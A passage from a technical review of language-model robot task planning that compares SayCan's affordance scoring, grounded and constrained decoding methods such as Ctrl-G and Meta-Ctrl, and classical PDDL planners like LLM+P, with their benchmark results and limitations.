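Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan, using Google's language model PaLM, by giving 101 instructions to a mobile robot with one arm. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74% of them successfully. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Three people rated each plan and each run, and at least two had to approve for it to count as a success.

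Without affordance scores, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. A version in which the model wrote freely and a program matched each step to the nearest skill reached 74%, only ten points below the version with affordance scores. In these figures, affordance scores halve the failure rate, from 33% to 16%, although Ahn and colleagues write that they nearly double performance.

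The affordance scores helped most, as they should, on the eleven instructions that tested whether the robot took its current situation into account, for example by starting it with the Coke can already in its hand. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with the scores, compared with two without them. On fifteen instructions that spelled out the steps, the scores made no difference. Overall, 35% of SayCan's errors came from the affordance scores and 65% from the language model, which often stopped before a long task was finished.

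This robot also relied on hand-written conditions more than the idea suggests. Only the scores for picking things up were learned, and even those had to be rescaled by hand. Navigation scores were based on distance. Putting an object down always scored 1, on the grounds that the language model would already put the pick-up step first. Another rule kept the robot from repeating a skill it had just completed.

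When Ahn and colleagues added drawers, they counted every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to a drawer. Under that rule, taking chips out of a closed drawer is as feasible as opening it, which is the same problem as with the closed fridge. The plans were still correct in all 21 trials, so the language model must have got the order right without the feasibility scores, with help from example plans in the prompt. The robot completed only a third of the plans, mostly because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

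Nor is learning from experience cheap. Training the value functions took 16 specialized chips about 100 hours, with 6,000 ordinary processors running alongside them.

### Scoring one token at a time

SayCan scores every skill before every step. Raman and colleagues point out that a plan of *n* steps with a library of |*S*| skills therefore takes |*S*| · *n* evaluations, while the work for a model that writes its own steps grows only with *n*. Scoring every skill is practical for a small library, but not for the tens of thousands of action-object combinations in VirtualHome. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to ask the language model for a handful of useful skills and score only those.

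Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, do without the list. They apply the product to each token as the model writes, choosing the token *wₙ* that maximizes

*p*_LLM(*wₙ* | *w*₁, …, *wₙ*₋₁, *ℓ*) · *p*_G(*w*₁, …, *wₙ* | *s*),

where *ℓ* is now the user's instruction. The second factor, the grounding function, rates the unfinished command against the scene. "Pick up" should score well if the robot can pick up anything at all, and the score should fall only when the name of an unreachable object appears. By then the model has committed itself to picking something up, and opening the fridge is no longer an option. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several unfinished commands in play. In a simulated task with blocks and bowls, the success rate was 35% without grounding, 60% when the system took the best token each time, and 77% with beam search.

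A low score discourages an infeasible step but doesn't exclude it, because a high enough probability from the language model can outweigh the score. If the model gives "pick up the milk" a probability of 0.99 and "open the fridge" 0.005, and their affordance scores are 0.01 and 0.9, the products are 0.0099 and 0.0045, and the robot reaches for the milk. Huang, Xia and colleagues keep this property even in their safety rule, which gives commands that mention a knife or a red box a tiny constant instead of zero so that the combined probability stays above zero. The system can therefore still rank its options when all of them look bad, but it lacks the guarantee that a hard limit on tokens would give.

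In a direct comparison, SayCan succeeded 64% of the time and the simplest version of Grounded Decoding 50%, but SayCan used 113.7 times as many tokens. Beam search reached 60% with only 4.3 times as many tokens as the simplest version, so scoring the full list is hard to justify. The largest gain over an ungrounded model, from 11% to 79%, came on box-packing tasks, where hand-written rules about hazards and the user's preferences supplied part of the score. Huang, Xia and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single grounding function could work across many settings.

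### Using the scene without training

A system can also account for feasibility without learning a value function. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, gave the planner a list of the objects in a VirtualHome scene and the relations between them. They first used this list to choose the example plan in the prompt, favoring tasks that people had carried out in similar surroundings. Then they ranked each candidate step by a weighted sum of five scores: how likely the model was to write it, how closely it matched an allowed action, how closely its object names matched objects in the scene, how well those objects fitted the rest of the plan, and how near they were to the objects in the previous step. They also penalized repeated steps.

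Compared with the method of Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, executability (the share of steps that ran before the plan failed) rose from 16.4% to 50.8%, and correctness rose from 33.3% to 49.0%. The "310% improvement" in the paper's summary means the new executability figure is 3.1 times the old one. Each step took 1.4 seconds to compute instead of 0.8.

Most of the gain in executability came from the two scores that match and relate objects, which raised it to 43.9% by themselves. Everything else added about six points. The method therefore mainly prevented steps that named objects the room didn't contain. It could not use an object's state directly when ranking steps, so a closed fridge would not have lowered the score of "grab milk".

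The correctness figures measure how far the changes a plan made to the scene overlap with those of a human-written plan. When Gramopadhye and Szafir tried a smaller language model, its plans averaged about one step, and few of those steps ran, yet correctness was still 33.4%. The baseline's 33.3% therefore seems to be roughly the score for a plan that changes almost nothing. Both methods also ran on GPT2-large, a weak model even in 2022, which left plenty of room for improvement.

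### Feasible steps that don't advance the task

The main objection to scoring actions by feasibility, which also applies to step checks, is that an action can be feasible without bringing the goal any closer. The best evidence is Raman and colleagues' comparison of SayCan and CAPE, which gave SayCan perfect affordance scores taken from VirtualHome's own rules. All of SayCan's plans were executable, but judges accepted only 28.89% of them, ten percentage points fewer than for resampling and almost 21 fewer than for the best version of CAPE. Because so few plans were rated, the gap between SayCan and resampling could be partly chance, but the gap between SayCan and CAPE is too large for that.

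Their explanation is that affordance scores "funnel" the planner. The action that would remove the obstacle is feasible but has a low probability under the language model, so the planner chooses another feasible action. They give this explanation when discussing their robot tests, where SayCan's plans were correct 28.33% of the time, but it also fits the simulator result. To see how this can happen in the milk example, suppose the language model gives "pick up the milk" a probability of 0.85, "open the fridge" 0.05 and "go to the table" 0.10. With the same affordance scores as before, the products are 0.043, 0.040 and 0.095, so the robot goes to the table without the milk. No error has occurred, so the model gets no feedback that the fridge was in the way.

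The test is less damaging to SayCan because it limited which actions could be scored. To keep the cost down, Raman and colleagues scored at most 1,500 of the more than 50,000 action-object pairs at each step. The model first wrote a draft step, and a program collected the 500 most similar actions and up to 1,000 others involving the same object. If the draft was "grab milk", "open fridge" could be scored only if it was among the 500 most similar actions. They argue that the list would still contain the actions the model found most probable, but it could omit a needed step that neither resembled the draft nor involved its object. Some of the funneling may come from such omissions.

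In the experiment with perfect feasibility scores, every score is 0 or 1, so multiplying by it only filters out infeasible actions. The experiment is good evidence that removing those actions doesn't make a plan correct, but it doesn't test graded scores that a robot has learned. Raman and colleagues also tried a noisy version, in which 6% of the judgments were wrong, and correctness fell to 22.59%. They calculated the 6% by multiplying SayCan's share of failed plans by the share of errors that came from affordances. That is a rate per task, but they applied it to each of 1,500 candidates, which produces up to 90 mistakes at every step, probably far more than the real robot made.

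Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, also considered this kind of planning short-sighted, and added a third factor to the product, an estimate of how much the action will help in the long run. In their example, picking up a red key and picking up a green ball are equally feasible, but the payoff estimate favors the ball. They also search over whole sequences of actions instead of committing to one at a time. They train their feasibility model on expert demonstrations to pick out the expert's action from a few alternatives. Some of those alternatives may also have been feasible, so the score probably mixes what the agent can do with what an expert would do.

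A more recent experiment better separates whether an action is feasible from whether it is useful. Banerjee (2026), in *CWM*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to score actions in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. Given one valid action among several bad ones, the model ranked the valid one first 96.0% of the time, up from 75.0% before training. Banerjee then had the trained model rank every action the simulator would accept at each step of a task. The expert's choice came first in only 14.5% of steps and in the top ten in 60.2%, even on types of task included in the training data. A planner that kept only the ten best-scoring actions would therefore have discarded the expert's next step about 40% of the time.

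### What a learned score can add

Defenders of affordance scoring can reply that VirtualHome leaves out the uncertainty that learned scores are meant to handle. Its rules determine exactly which actions work, so a learned score can at best reproduce those rules. A physical robot may see an object that is just out of reach, or one that its gripper can't hold, and few action models describe such cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that planners combining symbolic actions with robot motion offer guarantees that depend on conditions and geometric models that people specify by hand. However, SayCan cannot do a task that needs a skill outside its library.

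Researchers still multiply a language model's score by an affordance score, as in *ConceptBot* (Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025). *ConceptBot* bases its affordance score on the camera's detection confidence, whether the object fits the gripper, and whether it is fragile or dangerous. It gets the language model's score by asking GPT-4o-mini for the next action five times and counting the votes. An action with no votes scores zero however feasible it is, so the affordance score has less influence than in SayCan, where the language model gives every skill a probability.

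Leanza and colleagues also reran SayCan with GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded on every unambiguous request but on only 31% of those where the user hinted at what was needed, such as "I got the plate dirty!" ConceptBot, which looks up background knowledge about the objects and the request, reached 87%. Judges counted only the safest and most stable solution as correct, which suits ConceptBot. Even so, a newer language model and a feasibility score were not enough to work out what the user wanted.

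Other recent systems combine learned scores with something closer to a step check. The two-armed robot in *Semantic-Geometric Task Representations for Bimanual Manipulation from Human Demonstrations* (2026) ranks action-object pairs by probability, then by how well the predicted motion fits movements it has learned. Before the robot acts, a hard test rejects anything outside its workspace, and the planner has to choose again.

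The benchmark in *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) changes household tasks in AI2-THOR so that a microwave may be occupied or a cloth dirty, without the instruction mentioning it. SayCan and several other planners did much worse on these tasks, even with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues trained a small vision-language model to judge from the camera image whether an object is ready to use, and it was more accurate than GPT-4o. When the object isn't ready, the system postpones the action and asks a language model what would make it possible, such as waiting for the microwave or washing the cloth. Adding this to existing planners raised their success rate in unfamiliar rooms by up to 73% in relative terms. The system treats the learned judgment as a precondition that either holds or doesn't, and when it doesn't, the system tries to fix the problem instead of ranking the action lower.

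## The case for making infeasible steps impossible to generate

A model that is shown an error message may still repeat its mistake, and a low affordance score won't stop an infeasible step if the model gives that step a high enough probability. Supporters of constrained decoding want to make such steps impossible to generate. Before the model chooses each token, a program removes every token that could only lead to a step with an unmet precondition, so "grab milk" can't appear in the plan while the fridge is closed. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) object to retrying because it isn't guaranteed to end and each attempt takes more computation.

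Some evidence suggests that models can keep retrying without success. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models act one step at a time in ALFWorld and told them whenever an action failed. A model with four billion parameters immediately repeated a failed action 72% of the time and completed only 1% of the tasks in which an action had failed. A model with 27 billion parameters repeated failed actions 18% of the time and completed 26% of such tasks. However, the error message described the action only as "invalid or unreachable", which is less informative than CAPE's most detailed message. The models also worked from camera images, so some of these failures probably had little to do with preconditions.

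### From a grammar to a mask that follows the state

Constrained decoding sets the probabilities of some next tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. The set of removed tokens is called a mask.

The simplest rule to enforce is a grammar, a formal description of which strings are well formed. For a household plan, the grammar can require an action from the allowed list, followed by the right number of objects from the scene. In *constrained decoding*, a parser follows the text as the model writes it, and the decoder removes any token that would make a well-formed plan impossible. In rejection sampling, the model writes complete outputs and a program discards the ones that break the grammar. Constrained decoding became popular because rejection sampling is inefficient, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). When the grammar is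 strict and the output is long, rejection sampling may discard almost everything the model writes.

A grammar prevents malformed steps and invented objects, but it has no access to the state of the kitchen. "Grab milk" is the same string whether the fridge is open or closed, so the grammar permits it in both cases. To block it only when the fridge is closed, the mask has to change as the plan proceeds.

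Albinhassan and colleagues build such a mask from a PDDL action model. Let *s* be the current symbolic state, *u* the part of the next action that the model has already written, and tok(*a*) the sequence of tokens that spells action *a*. The mask permits a token *v* if

*u* · *v* ∈ Prefix({tok(*a*) : pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*}),

where *u* · *v* is the text with *v* added, and Prefix collects every possible beginning of the strings in the set. In other words, the new text must still be the beginning of at least one applicable action. The decoder then chooses according to

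*p*_C(*v* | *s*, *u*) ∝ *p*(*v* | *u*) · 1[*v* is permitted],

where *p* is the model's own probability and the last factor is 1 or 0. Each time the model completes an action, the program updates the state by the STRIPS rule and works out a new mask.

Suppose the agent is standing at the closed fridge with an empty hand and nothing else within reach. It can only open the fridge or walk somewhere else. No applicable action begins with "grab", so the mask removes that token even if the model assigns it a high probability. If the model generates "open fridge", the update adds open(fridge) to the state, and "grab milk" becomes available for the next step.

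Induction shows that every plan written this way is executable under the action model. The first action must be applicable in the starting state, because the mask permits nothing else. If the first *i* actions are applicable in order and lead to state *s*ᵢ, the mask lets the model complete only an action whose preconditions hold in *s*ᵢ. The first *i* + 1 actions are therefore applicable too, and the update gives the state for the next round. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the language model, so even a model that chose its tokens at random would produce an executable plan, though the plan probably wouldn't be useful.

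### Why the mask needs to look ahead

A mask that checks only whether some valid continuation exists can distort the model's output. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. Without the mask, only 1% of outputs beginning with A would be valid, compared with 90% of those beginning with B. Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask keeps both, and the decoder picks A nine times in ten.

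Rejection sampling would usually return an output beginning with B. Without the mask, valid outputs beginning with A make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of what the model generates, and those beginning with B make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so B comes first in 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 91% of valid outputs. The mask guarantees a valid output, but usually one to which the model assigns very low probability.

The same thing can happen at the fridge. If a cup is within reach, "grab cup" is applicable, so the mask must permit "grab". The model gives "grab" a high probability because it would nearly always continue with "milk". But after the model writes "grab", the mask removes "milk" and leaves only "cup". Every step is executable, but the robot picks up a cup that nobody asked for and, if it has only one arm, must put the cup down before it can open the fridge.

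Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the problem with Mixtral, an open-weight model. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string beginning with 1, and only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

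The remedy is to weight each token by what is likely to follow it. Park and colleagues define the "expected future grammaticality" *c*(*w*₁…*w*ᵢ) as the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid output. The correct probability for the next token is then

*Q*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁…*w*ᵢ₋₁) ∝ *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁…*w*ᵢ₋₁) · *c*(*w*₁…*w*ᵢ).

In the example above, *c* is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. An ordinary mask in effect rounds every positive value of *c* up to 1.

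Calculating *c* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and there are far too many. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns *c* by generating outputs repeatedly. It starts with an ordinary mask, records how much probability the mask removed along each output, and lowers its estimates accordingly. The estimates eventually converge on the true values, but on some problems they had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. Of 30 program-writing problems, ASAp and the ordinary mask solved about the same ones, but how often each succeeded on a given problem could differ widely. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for the mask. On another, it did so only 69 times, compared with 363 for the mask, because the mask's bias happened to favor the most likely answer.

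A robot can't generate 2,000 plans before it acts. Researchers have since looked for corrections that need less computation, mostly for code and text. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) learns a correction for each grammar from 1,000 unconstrained outputs, using the parser's state as a summary of what the model has written so far. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model to produce good outputs while constrained by a grammar. On two language tasks, one output from the trained model scored better than the results of methods that sample ten.

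*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, the approach that has reached robotics. Ctrl-G estimates *c* with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of sequences that is trained on the language model's outputs. It represents the constraint as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads tokens, and accepts the text if it finishes in the right state. With a given number of tokens left, the chance of success depends only on the current states of the hidden Markov model and the automaton, so a program can calculate it for every pair of states by working backwards from the end of the text. For *n* tokens, *h* hidden states and an automaton with *m* transitions, this takes on the order of *nmh*² operations.

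The hidden Markov model is only an approximation, but the guarantee holds even when the approximation is poor. If a token leaves no valid continuation, its estimate is exactly zero and the decoder can't choose it. The quality of the approximation affects only the choice among valid continuations. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a sentence that must end in "in the park". Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park", while a tool with an ordinary mask wrote an unrelated fragment and added the phrase to the end.

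### Separating the spelling from the preconditions

Meta-Ctrl applies Ctrl-G to robot plans. The obvious approach, a single automaton that checks both the spelling of a plan and its preconditions, would need 350 million states for a typical VirtualHome task, and the look-ahead calculation would take up 107 terabytes of memory. Checking preconditions requires a different state for every relevant combination of facts, such as where the agent is, what is in each hand, which containers are open and which parts of the goal are complete. Checking spelling requires states that track brackets, quotation marks and half-written names. The combined automaton needs a state for every pairing of the two.

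Yidou-Weng and colleagues avoid this by using two automata. Preconditions depend on which actions occur and in what order, not on the punctuation between them, so the team defines a "meta-token" for each action together with its objects, such as OPEN(dishwasher). The spelling automaton reads every token, while the precondition automaton advances only when the model completes an action.

The decoder still has to judge actions that are only half written. It considers every action *a* that the current text could turn into and calculates

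*P*(valid | text) = Σₐ *P*(*a* | text) · *P*(well formed | text, *a*) · *P*(rules and goal satisfied | actions so far, *a*).

In the fridge example, the preconditions of "grab milk" don't hold, so it adds nothing to the sum for the token "grab". Any weight "grab" receives comes from "grab cup", which doesn't bring the agent closer to the milk, so "open" should score better.

Splitting the calculation this way loses nothing as long as each sequence of actions can be written in tokens in only one way, which Yidou-Weng and colleagues ensure by fixing how the text divides into tokens. The total number of states is now the sum of the automata's sizes instead of their product. The total falls from 350 million to 57,000, which automata with about 50,000 and 7,000 states, for example, would explain. Memory use falls from 107 terabytes to 1.6 gigabytes, and computation by a factor of about 1,900.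 Each token takes about as long to generate as it would without constraints (20.6 and 20.9 milliseconds), although building the automata takes roughly three seconds for each task.

### What Meta-Ctrl adds to a weak model

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested the system mainly with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. On Li and colleagues' VirtualHome tasks, the share of plans that completed the task rose from 21.3% to 90.4%, and the share that were executable from 23.6% to 97.7%. Problems with the benchmark could account for all of the roughly eight plans that were not executable. Four tasks had no goal, so the correct answer was an empty plan, which the benchmark's program could not read. Four other plans used a "plug in" action that the prompt lists but the program rejects.

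The results on Watch-And-Help show more clearly that a grammar alone is not enough. Without constraints, the newer Llama 3.1 8B completed none of 100 tasks, and only one of its plans was executable. Enforcing only the grammar changed neither figure, because most of the model's output was already well formed. With the full system, all the plans were executable and 47 completed the task. Under the same rules, most plans from ProgPrompt, in which the model writes its own assertions, failed because of unmet preconditions. Of its 100 plans, 60 stopped at picking something up and 31 at putting something down, for reasons such as full hands or a closed container.

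On BEHAVIOR, Meta-Ctrl raised the share of executable plans from 16% to 89%, but task success rose only from 10% to 34%. With gpt-oss-20B, a larger model, executability rose from 51% to 90% while task success stayed at 40%. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute this to what the prompts contain. A VirtualHome prompt lists each object's properties, such as whether it can be opened, and 82% of the preconditions can be read directly from it, compared with 24% for BEHAVIOR. The researchers filled in the remaining BEHAVIOR preconditions from the benchmark's published catalogue of objects and a few general rules, which also block some valid plans.

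These gains in task success come partly from the goal, which Meta-Ctrl's automaton contains along with the preconditions. The model can't end its plan until the symbolic state satisfies that goal. In one published example, the robot has to take tools out of two boxes and put them on two shelves. Llama 3 8B on its own moves the boxes instead, while Meta-Ctrl moves the tools because only they appear in the goal. This works here because the benchmark supplies a formal goal, but a person asking a robot for breakfast doesn't provide one.

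Yidou-Weng and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, and this ablation gives a better idea of where the gains come from. All rows in the table below except the third use Llama 3 8B.

| Method | VirtualHome, task success | VirtualHome, executable | BEHAVIOR, task success | BEHAVIOR, executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 21.3% | 23.6% | 10% | 16% |
| Grammar only | 1.4% | 97.3% | 12% | 20% |
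| Search through the rules, no language model | 83.8% | 93.1% | 31% | 77% |
| Mask that keeps the goal reachable | 81.7% | 87.5% | 33% | 85% |
| Look-ahead, all actions equally likely | 90.7% | 97.7% | 36% | 89% |
| Look-ahead trained on the model's outputs | 90.4% | 97.7% | 34% | 89% |

With only a grammar constraining the output, 97.3% of the VirtualHome plans were executable, but only 1.4% achieved anything. The model tended to write the shortest well-formed plan. In a related test, the model had to list intermediate conditions instead of actions. Given the task of turning on a light, it stated that the character is next to the light. The simulator accepted this because it was already true, even though the light was still off.

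The most surprising result is the 83.8% for a simple search that tries sequences of actions in order of length, with no language model at all. Most of Meta-Ctrl's improvement on VirtualHome is therefore available from the rules and the goal. The language model adds about seven percentage points, mainly by choosing objects that a person would choose. On the VirtualHome version of the intermediate-conditions test it contributes more, raising success from 72.5% to 89.9%. On the BEHAVIOR version, however, the search without a language model completed 52 of 100 tasks and the full system only 36. (The search isn't a standard planner. A classical planner with the benchmark's own action model did much worse on VirtualHome.)

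Changing the language model also makes little difference with Meta-Ctrl. Without constraints, the newer Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B completed 50.8% and 47.5% of the VirtualHome tasks, more than twice as many as Llama 3 8B. With Meta-Ctrl, they completed 90.7% and 89.4%, about the same as Llama. This helps anyone who wants to run a small model on a robot, but it also suggests that the plans' success depends more on the rules than on the model's common sense.

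Look-ahead raises task success on VirtualHome by about nine points over a mask that checks only whether the goal is still reachable. In theory, look-ahead helps by restoring the language model's own relative probabilities for valid plans, but this experiment doesn't support that explanation. The version that treats all actions as equally likely contains no information about those probabilities, and it performs as well as the trained version. It favors actions that leave more or shorter ways to reach the goal, and that seems to be enough. Training can even be a disadvantage, because "sleep" and "plug in" never appeared in about 100 million tokens of the model's unconstrained output, so the trained version gives them almost no probability, even in tasks that require them.

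### Searching among executable plans

Albinhassan and colleagues use the mask only for preconditions and use search to reach the goal. Their system first sends a vision-language model around the home to find the objects relevant to the task and record their locations. It then plans from this list of facts without using any more images.

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial plans and spends most of its time on the branches that have done well so far. Each point in the tree, *n*, consists of a symbolic state *s* and a half-written action *u*. From there, the search picks the permitted token *v* with the highest value of

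*Q*(*n*, *v*) + *k* · *p*_C(*v* | *s*, *u*) · √*N*(*n*) / (1 + *N*(*n*, *v*)).

*Q* estimates how good the plans through that token are, *N*(*n*) and *N*(*n*, *v*) count how often the search has visited the point and tried the token, and *k* controls how much the search explores. The second part of the formula favors tokens to which the language model assigns high probability but which the search has rarely tried. This advantage shrinks as a token's count rises, so the search tries other tokens.

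A plan that reaches the goal receives a fixed reward. Any other plan scores −*h* − *λ* · length, where *h* estimates the remaining distance to the goal, using methods developed for classical planners, and *λ* is a small penalty for each action. If the model first chooses "grab cup" at the fridge, the resulting plan should score badly, and the search will return to that choice and try "open" instead.

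In ALFWorld, plans succeeded much more often when the mask and the search were combined than when either was used alone. With Qwen3.5-27B, 15.4% of tasks succeeded when the model wrote the most likely plan, 32.3% with the mask, 29.2% with the search, and 95.5% with both. All four versions started from the same list of facts. With the 4B model, the figures were 2.4%, 24.0%, 4.8% and 90.3%. The mask without a search yields plans that run but often miss the goal, while the search without a mask uses much of its limited time on plans that can't run. Using both also took fewer tokens than searching without the mask, by a factor of up to 1.5.

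In VirtualHome, either the mask or the search was enough for the 27B model. It reached 98.5% with the mask alone, 99.0% with the search alone, and 61.0% with neither. Those tasks took at most eight actions, while some ALFWorld plans took 30. A search is therefore most useful for long tasks, where an early choice can look reasonable but lead to a dead end.

Albinhassan and colleagues didn't test the search and the mask without the language model. Meta-Ctrl's ablation gives reason to suspect that the search would do quite well without the model, since the search has the goal in formal notation and a planner's estimate of the distance to it. The small difference between the 4B and 27B models also suggests this.

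The same group had already combined a mask with a search to solve text-based problems in *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026). *SEM-CTRL* expresses the rules as a grammar with logical conditions attached, and it distinguishes valid plans from correct ones. Its grammar omits the goal so that the same rules work for every puzzle, whereas Meta-Ctrl builds a new automaton for each task. On a sample of 50 Blocksworld puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B solved 6% with the mask alone, 12% with the search alone and 76% with both. On the full set of 600, Llama 3.1 70B with both solved 96.8%, close to the 98.5% of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Llama used fewer than half as many tokens as o4-mini, but checking the rules took an average of 36 seconds per puzzle.

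SEM-CTRL also provides the closest comparison between preventing invalid steps and checking for them afterwards. In one test, the model wrote several complete plans, and a program rejected those that broke a rule and kept the best of the rest. The 1B model solved 6% of the 50 puzzles this way. It solved 56% with the same number of attempts when the mask was applied during writing. For the 70B model, success rose from 66% to 90%. This is strong evidence against filtering finished plans, especially for a small model that seldom writes a valid one. It is weaker evidence against re-prompting, because the test gave the model no feedback on why a plan had failed. None of these studies compares constrained decoding with a system like CAPE using the same model and rules.

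### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only the written rules. Meta-Ctrl's rules for BEHAVIOR forbid taking something out of a closed container. Its published rules for "grab" in VirtualHome mention having a free hand and being close to the object, but not whether the object is behind a door. The *Structured Self-Consistency* rule has the same gap.

Masking also depends on the state the system believes it is in. Albinhassan and colleagues point out that their proof carries over to the simulator only if the action model is accurate and the system has identified the objects correctly. If the system mistakes a closed fridge for an open one, the mask will permit a step it should block. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest tracking several possible states instead of committing to one, but haven't tried it. In their tests on a physical robot arm, the remaining failures came from perception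 and from carrying out the movements.

Both household systems write the complete plan before the robot moves, using predicted effects. The robot would therefore still need to check the result of each action and be able to replan if, for example, it dropped the milk.

Meta-Ctrl also loses part of its guarantee when its rules make the goal unreachable, because it then falls back on the grammar alone. The plan is still well formed and names only real objects, but it can violate a precondition. Before relying on a plan, a user would therefore need to know whether the system had fallen back.

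## The case for handing the search to a planner

When Yidou-Weng and colleagues removed the language model from their system, a plain search through the rules still completed most of the VirtualHome tasks. Supporters of classical planning would expect this result. In their view, once somebody has written down what each action requires and changes, a search program can find a valid plan by itself, and a language model that guesses the steps only adds mistakes for a checker to catch. They would have the model translate the user's request into a formal goal or, at most, propose candidate plans.

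A classical planner begins with the starting state, finds the applicable actions, uses the STRIPS rule to compute the state each one leads to, and repeats this from the new states until it reaches the goal. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly, so planners such as Fast Downward estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the closest ones first. In the milk example, the goal is on(milk, table). Only "put" adds that fact, "put" requires holding(milk), and "grab" can supply that only when the fridge is open. Every sequence that reaches the goal therefore includes opening the fridge. Most of these planners are sound, meaning that any plan they return is valid under the action model. Most are also complete, meaning that they find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory.

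### From a request to a plan and back

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 only as a translator. PDDL divides a planning problem into two files. The domain file contains the action model, and an expert writes it once. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal, and GPT-4 writes a new one for each request.

One request describes five blocks in a single stack, with b1 at the bottom, then b2, b4, b3 and b5. The user wants b4 on b1, b1 on b2, and b3 on b5. A correct problem file would contain:

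```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
(:init (arm-empty) (on-table b1) (on b2 b1)
       (on b4 b2) (on b3 b4) (on b5 b3) (clear b5))
(:goal (and (on b4 b1) (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5)))
```

Without an example, GPT-4 left out the fact that b1 is on the table and invented the term "empty" for the state of the arm. After seeing one other request with its problem file, it produced a file that the planner could solve. In the resulting 12-action plan, the arm puts b5 on the table and b3 on top of it, sets b4 and b2 down on the table, then stacks b1 on b2 and b4 on b1. GPT-4 then translated the plan back into English. When GPT-4 planned the same task by itself, its fourth step put b2 on b5, although b3 was already on b5.

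Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P on 20 tasks in each of seven domains, most of them much harder than fetching milk. They compared it with GPT-4 planning alone, and gave both methods a worked example. LLM+P found a valid plan for 97 of the 140 tasks, while GPT-4 alone found one for 24. Without the example, none of the problem files GPT-4 wrote for the planner led to a solution. Proving that a plan was the best possible took longer than finding a valid one. In the cocktail-mixing domain, the planner found a valid plan for every task, but could prove within 200 seconds that it had the best plan for only 20% of them.

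Most of the failures came from errors in the problem file, such as missing starting facts. In a domain where robots paint floor tiles, GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected, and LLM+P solved none of the tasks. Such an omission is easy to notice because the planner reports that no plan exists. A false fact can do more harm, because if the file lists a closed fridge as open, the planner will return a plan that is valid according to the file but fails when the robot reaches the fridge.

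A planner can also minimize a plan's cost. Liu and colleagues asked a home robot with one gripper to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away a soup can from a side table. GPT-4's plan delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, at a cost of 31. The planner's plan carried the bottle to the side table, put it down, threw away the can and picked the bottle up again, at a cost of 22. A step check ignores cost and would have accepted either plan, since every step in both is applicable.

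### Letting the model write the action model

LLM+P still needs an expert to write the domain file. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), which trains language models to plan for robots, describes this modeling as laborious and brittle when the environment changes. *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach* (2026) argues that classical planners struggle when knowledge of the task is incomplete. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the action model too, so that people correct the rules once instead of correcting every plan.

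The prompt describes the robot and its surroundings, gives one or two examples from Blocksworld, and asks for a single action. GPT-4 writes the action's preconditions and effects in PDDL and explains each new predicate (the name of a type of fact, such as "open") in plain English. The program collects these predicates in a list that GPT-4 can reuse for later actions. The program then goes through all the actions again with the full list, because GPT-4 might overlook on the first pass that furniture can be closed if the action for opening furniture has not yet introduced a predicate for it.

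GPT-4 wrote 41 actions in this way, 22 of them for a one-armed household robot. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in them. Three were syntax errors, such as giving a predicate the wrong type of object, and the other 56 were factual. The rule for picking up an object did not account for other objects stacked on it. Another rule did not record that the robot could no longer pick up an item after mashing it, and a rule for using a blender made the same fact both true and false.

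A validator identified the syntax errors, people described the factual ones in ordinary English, and GPT-4 corrected all of them. The 56 factual errors took 59 messages to fix, because GPT-4 missed one correction the first time and introduced a new error twice. GPT-3.5, an older model, made more than 350 errors when it wrote the rules itself. When Guan and colleagues asked it to correct GPT-4's errors, it couldn't fix them all and sometimes introduced new ones. The results are good evidence that GPT-4 could carry out a correction once someone had explained it, but weaker evidence that ordinary users could maintain such rules, since experts had to find the errors first.

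With the corrected rules, Guan and colleagues compared three ways of solving 48 tasks:

| Method | Household (27 tasks) | Logistics (21 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with up to eight rounds of feedback | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward, with goals translated by GPT-4 | 95% | 100% |

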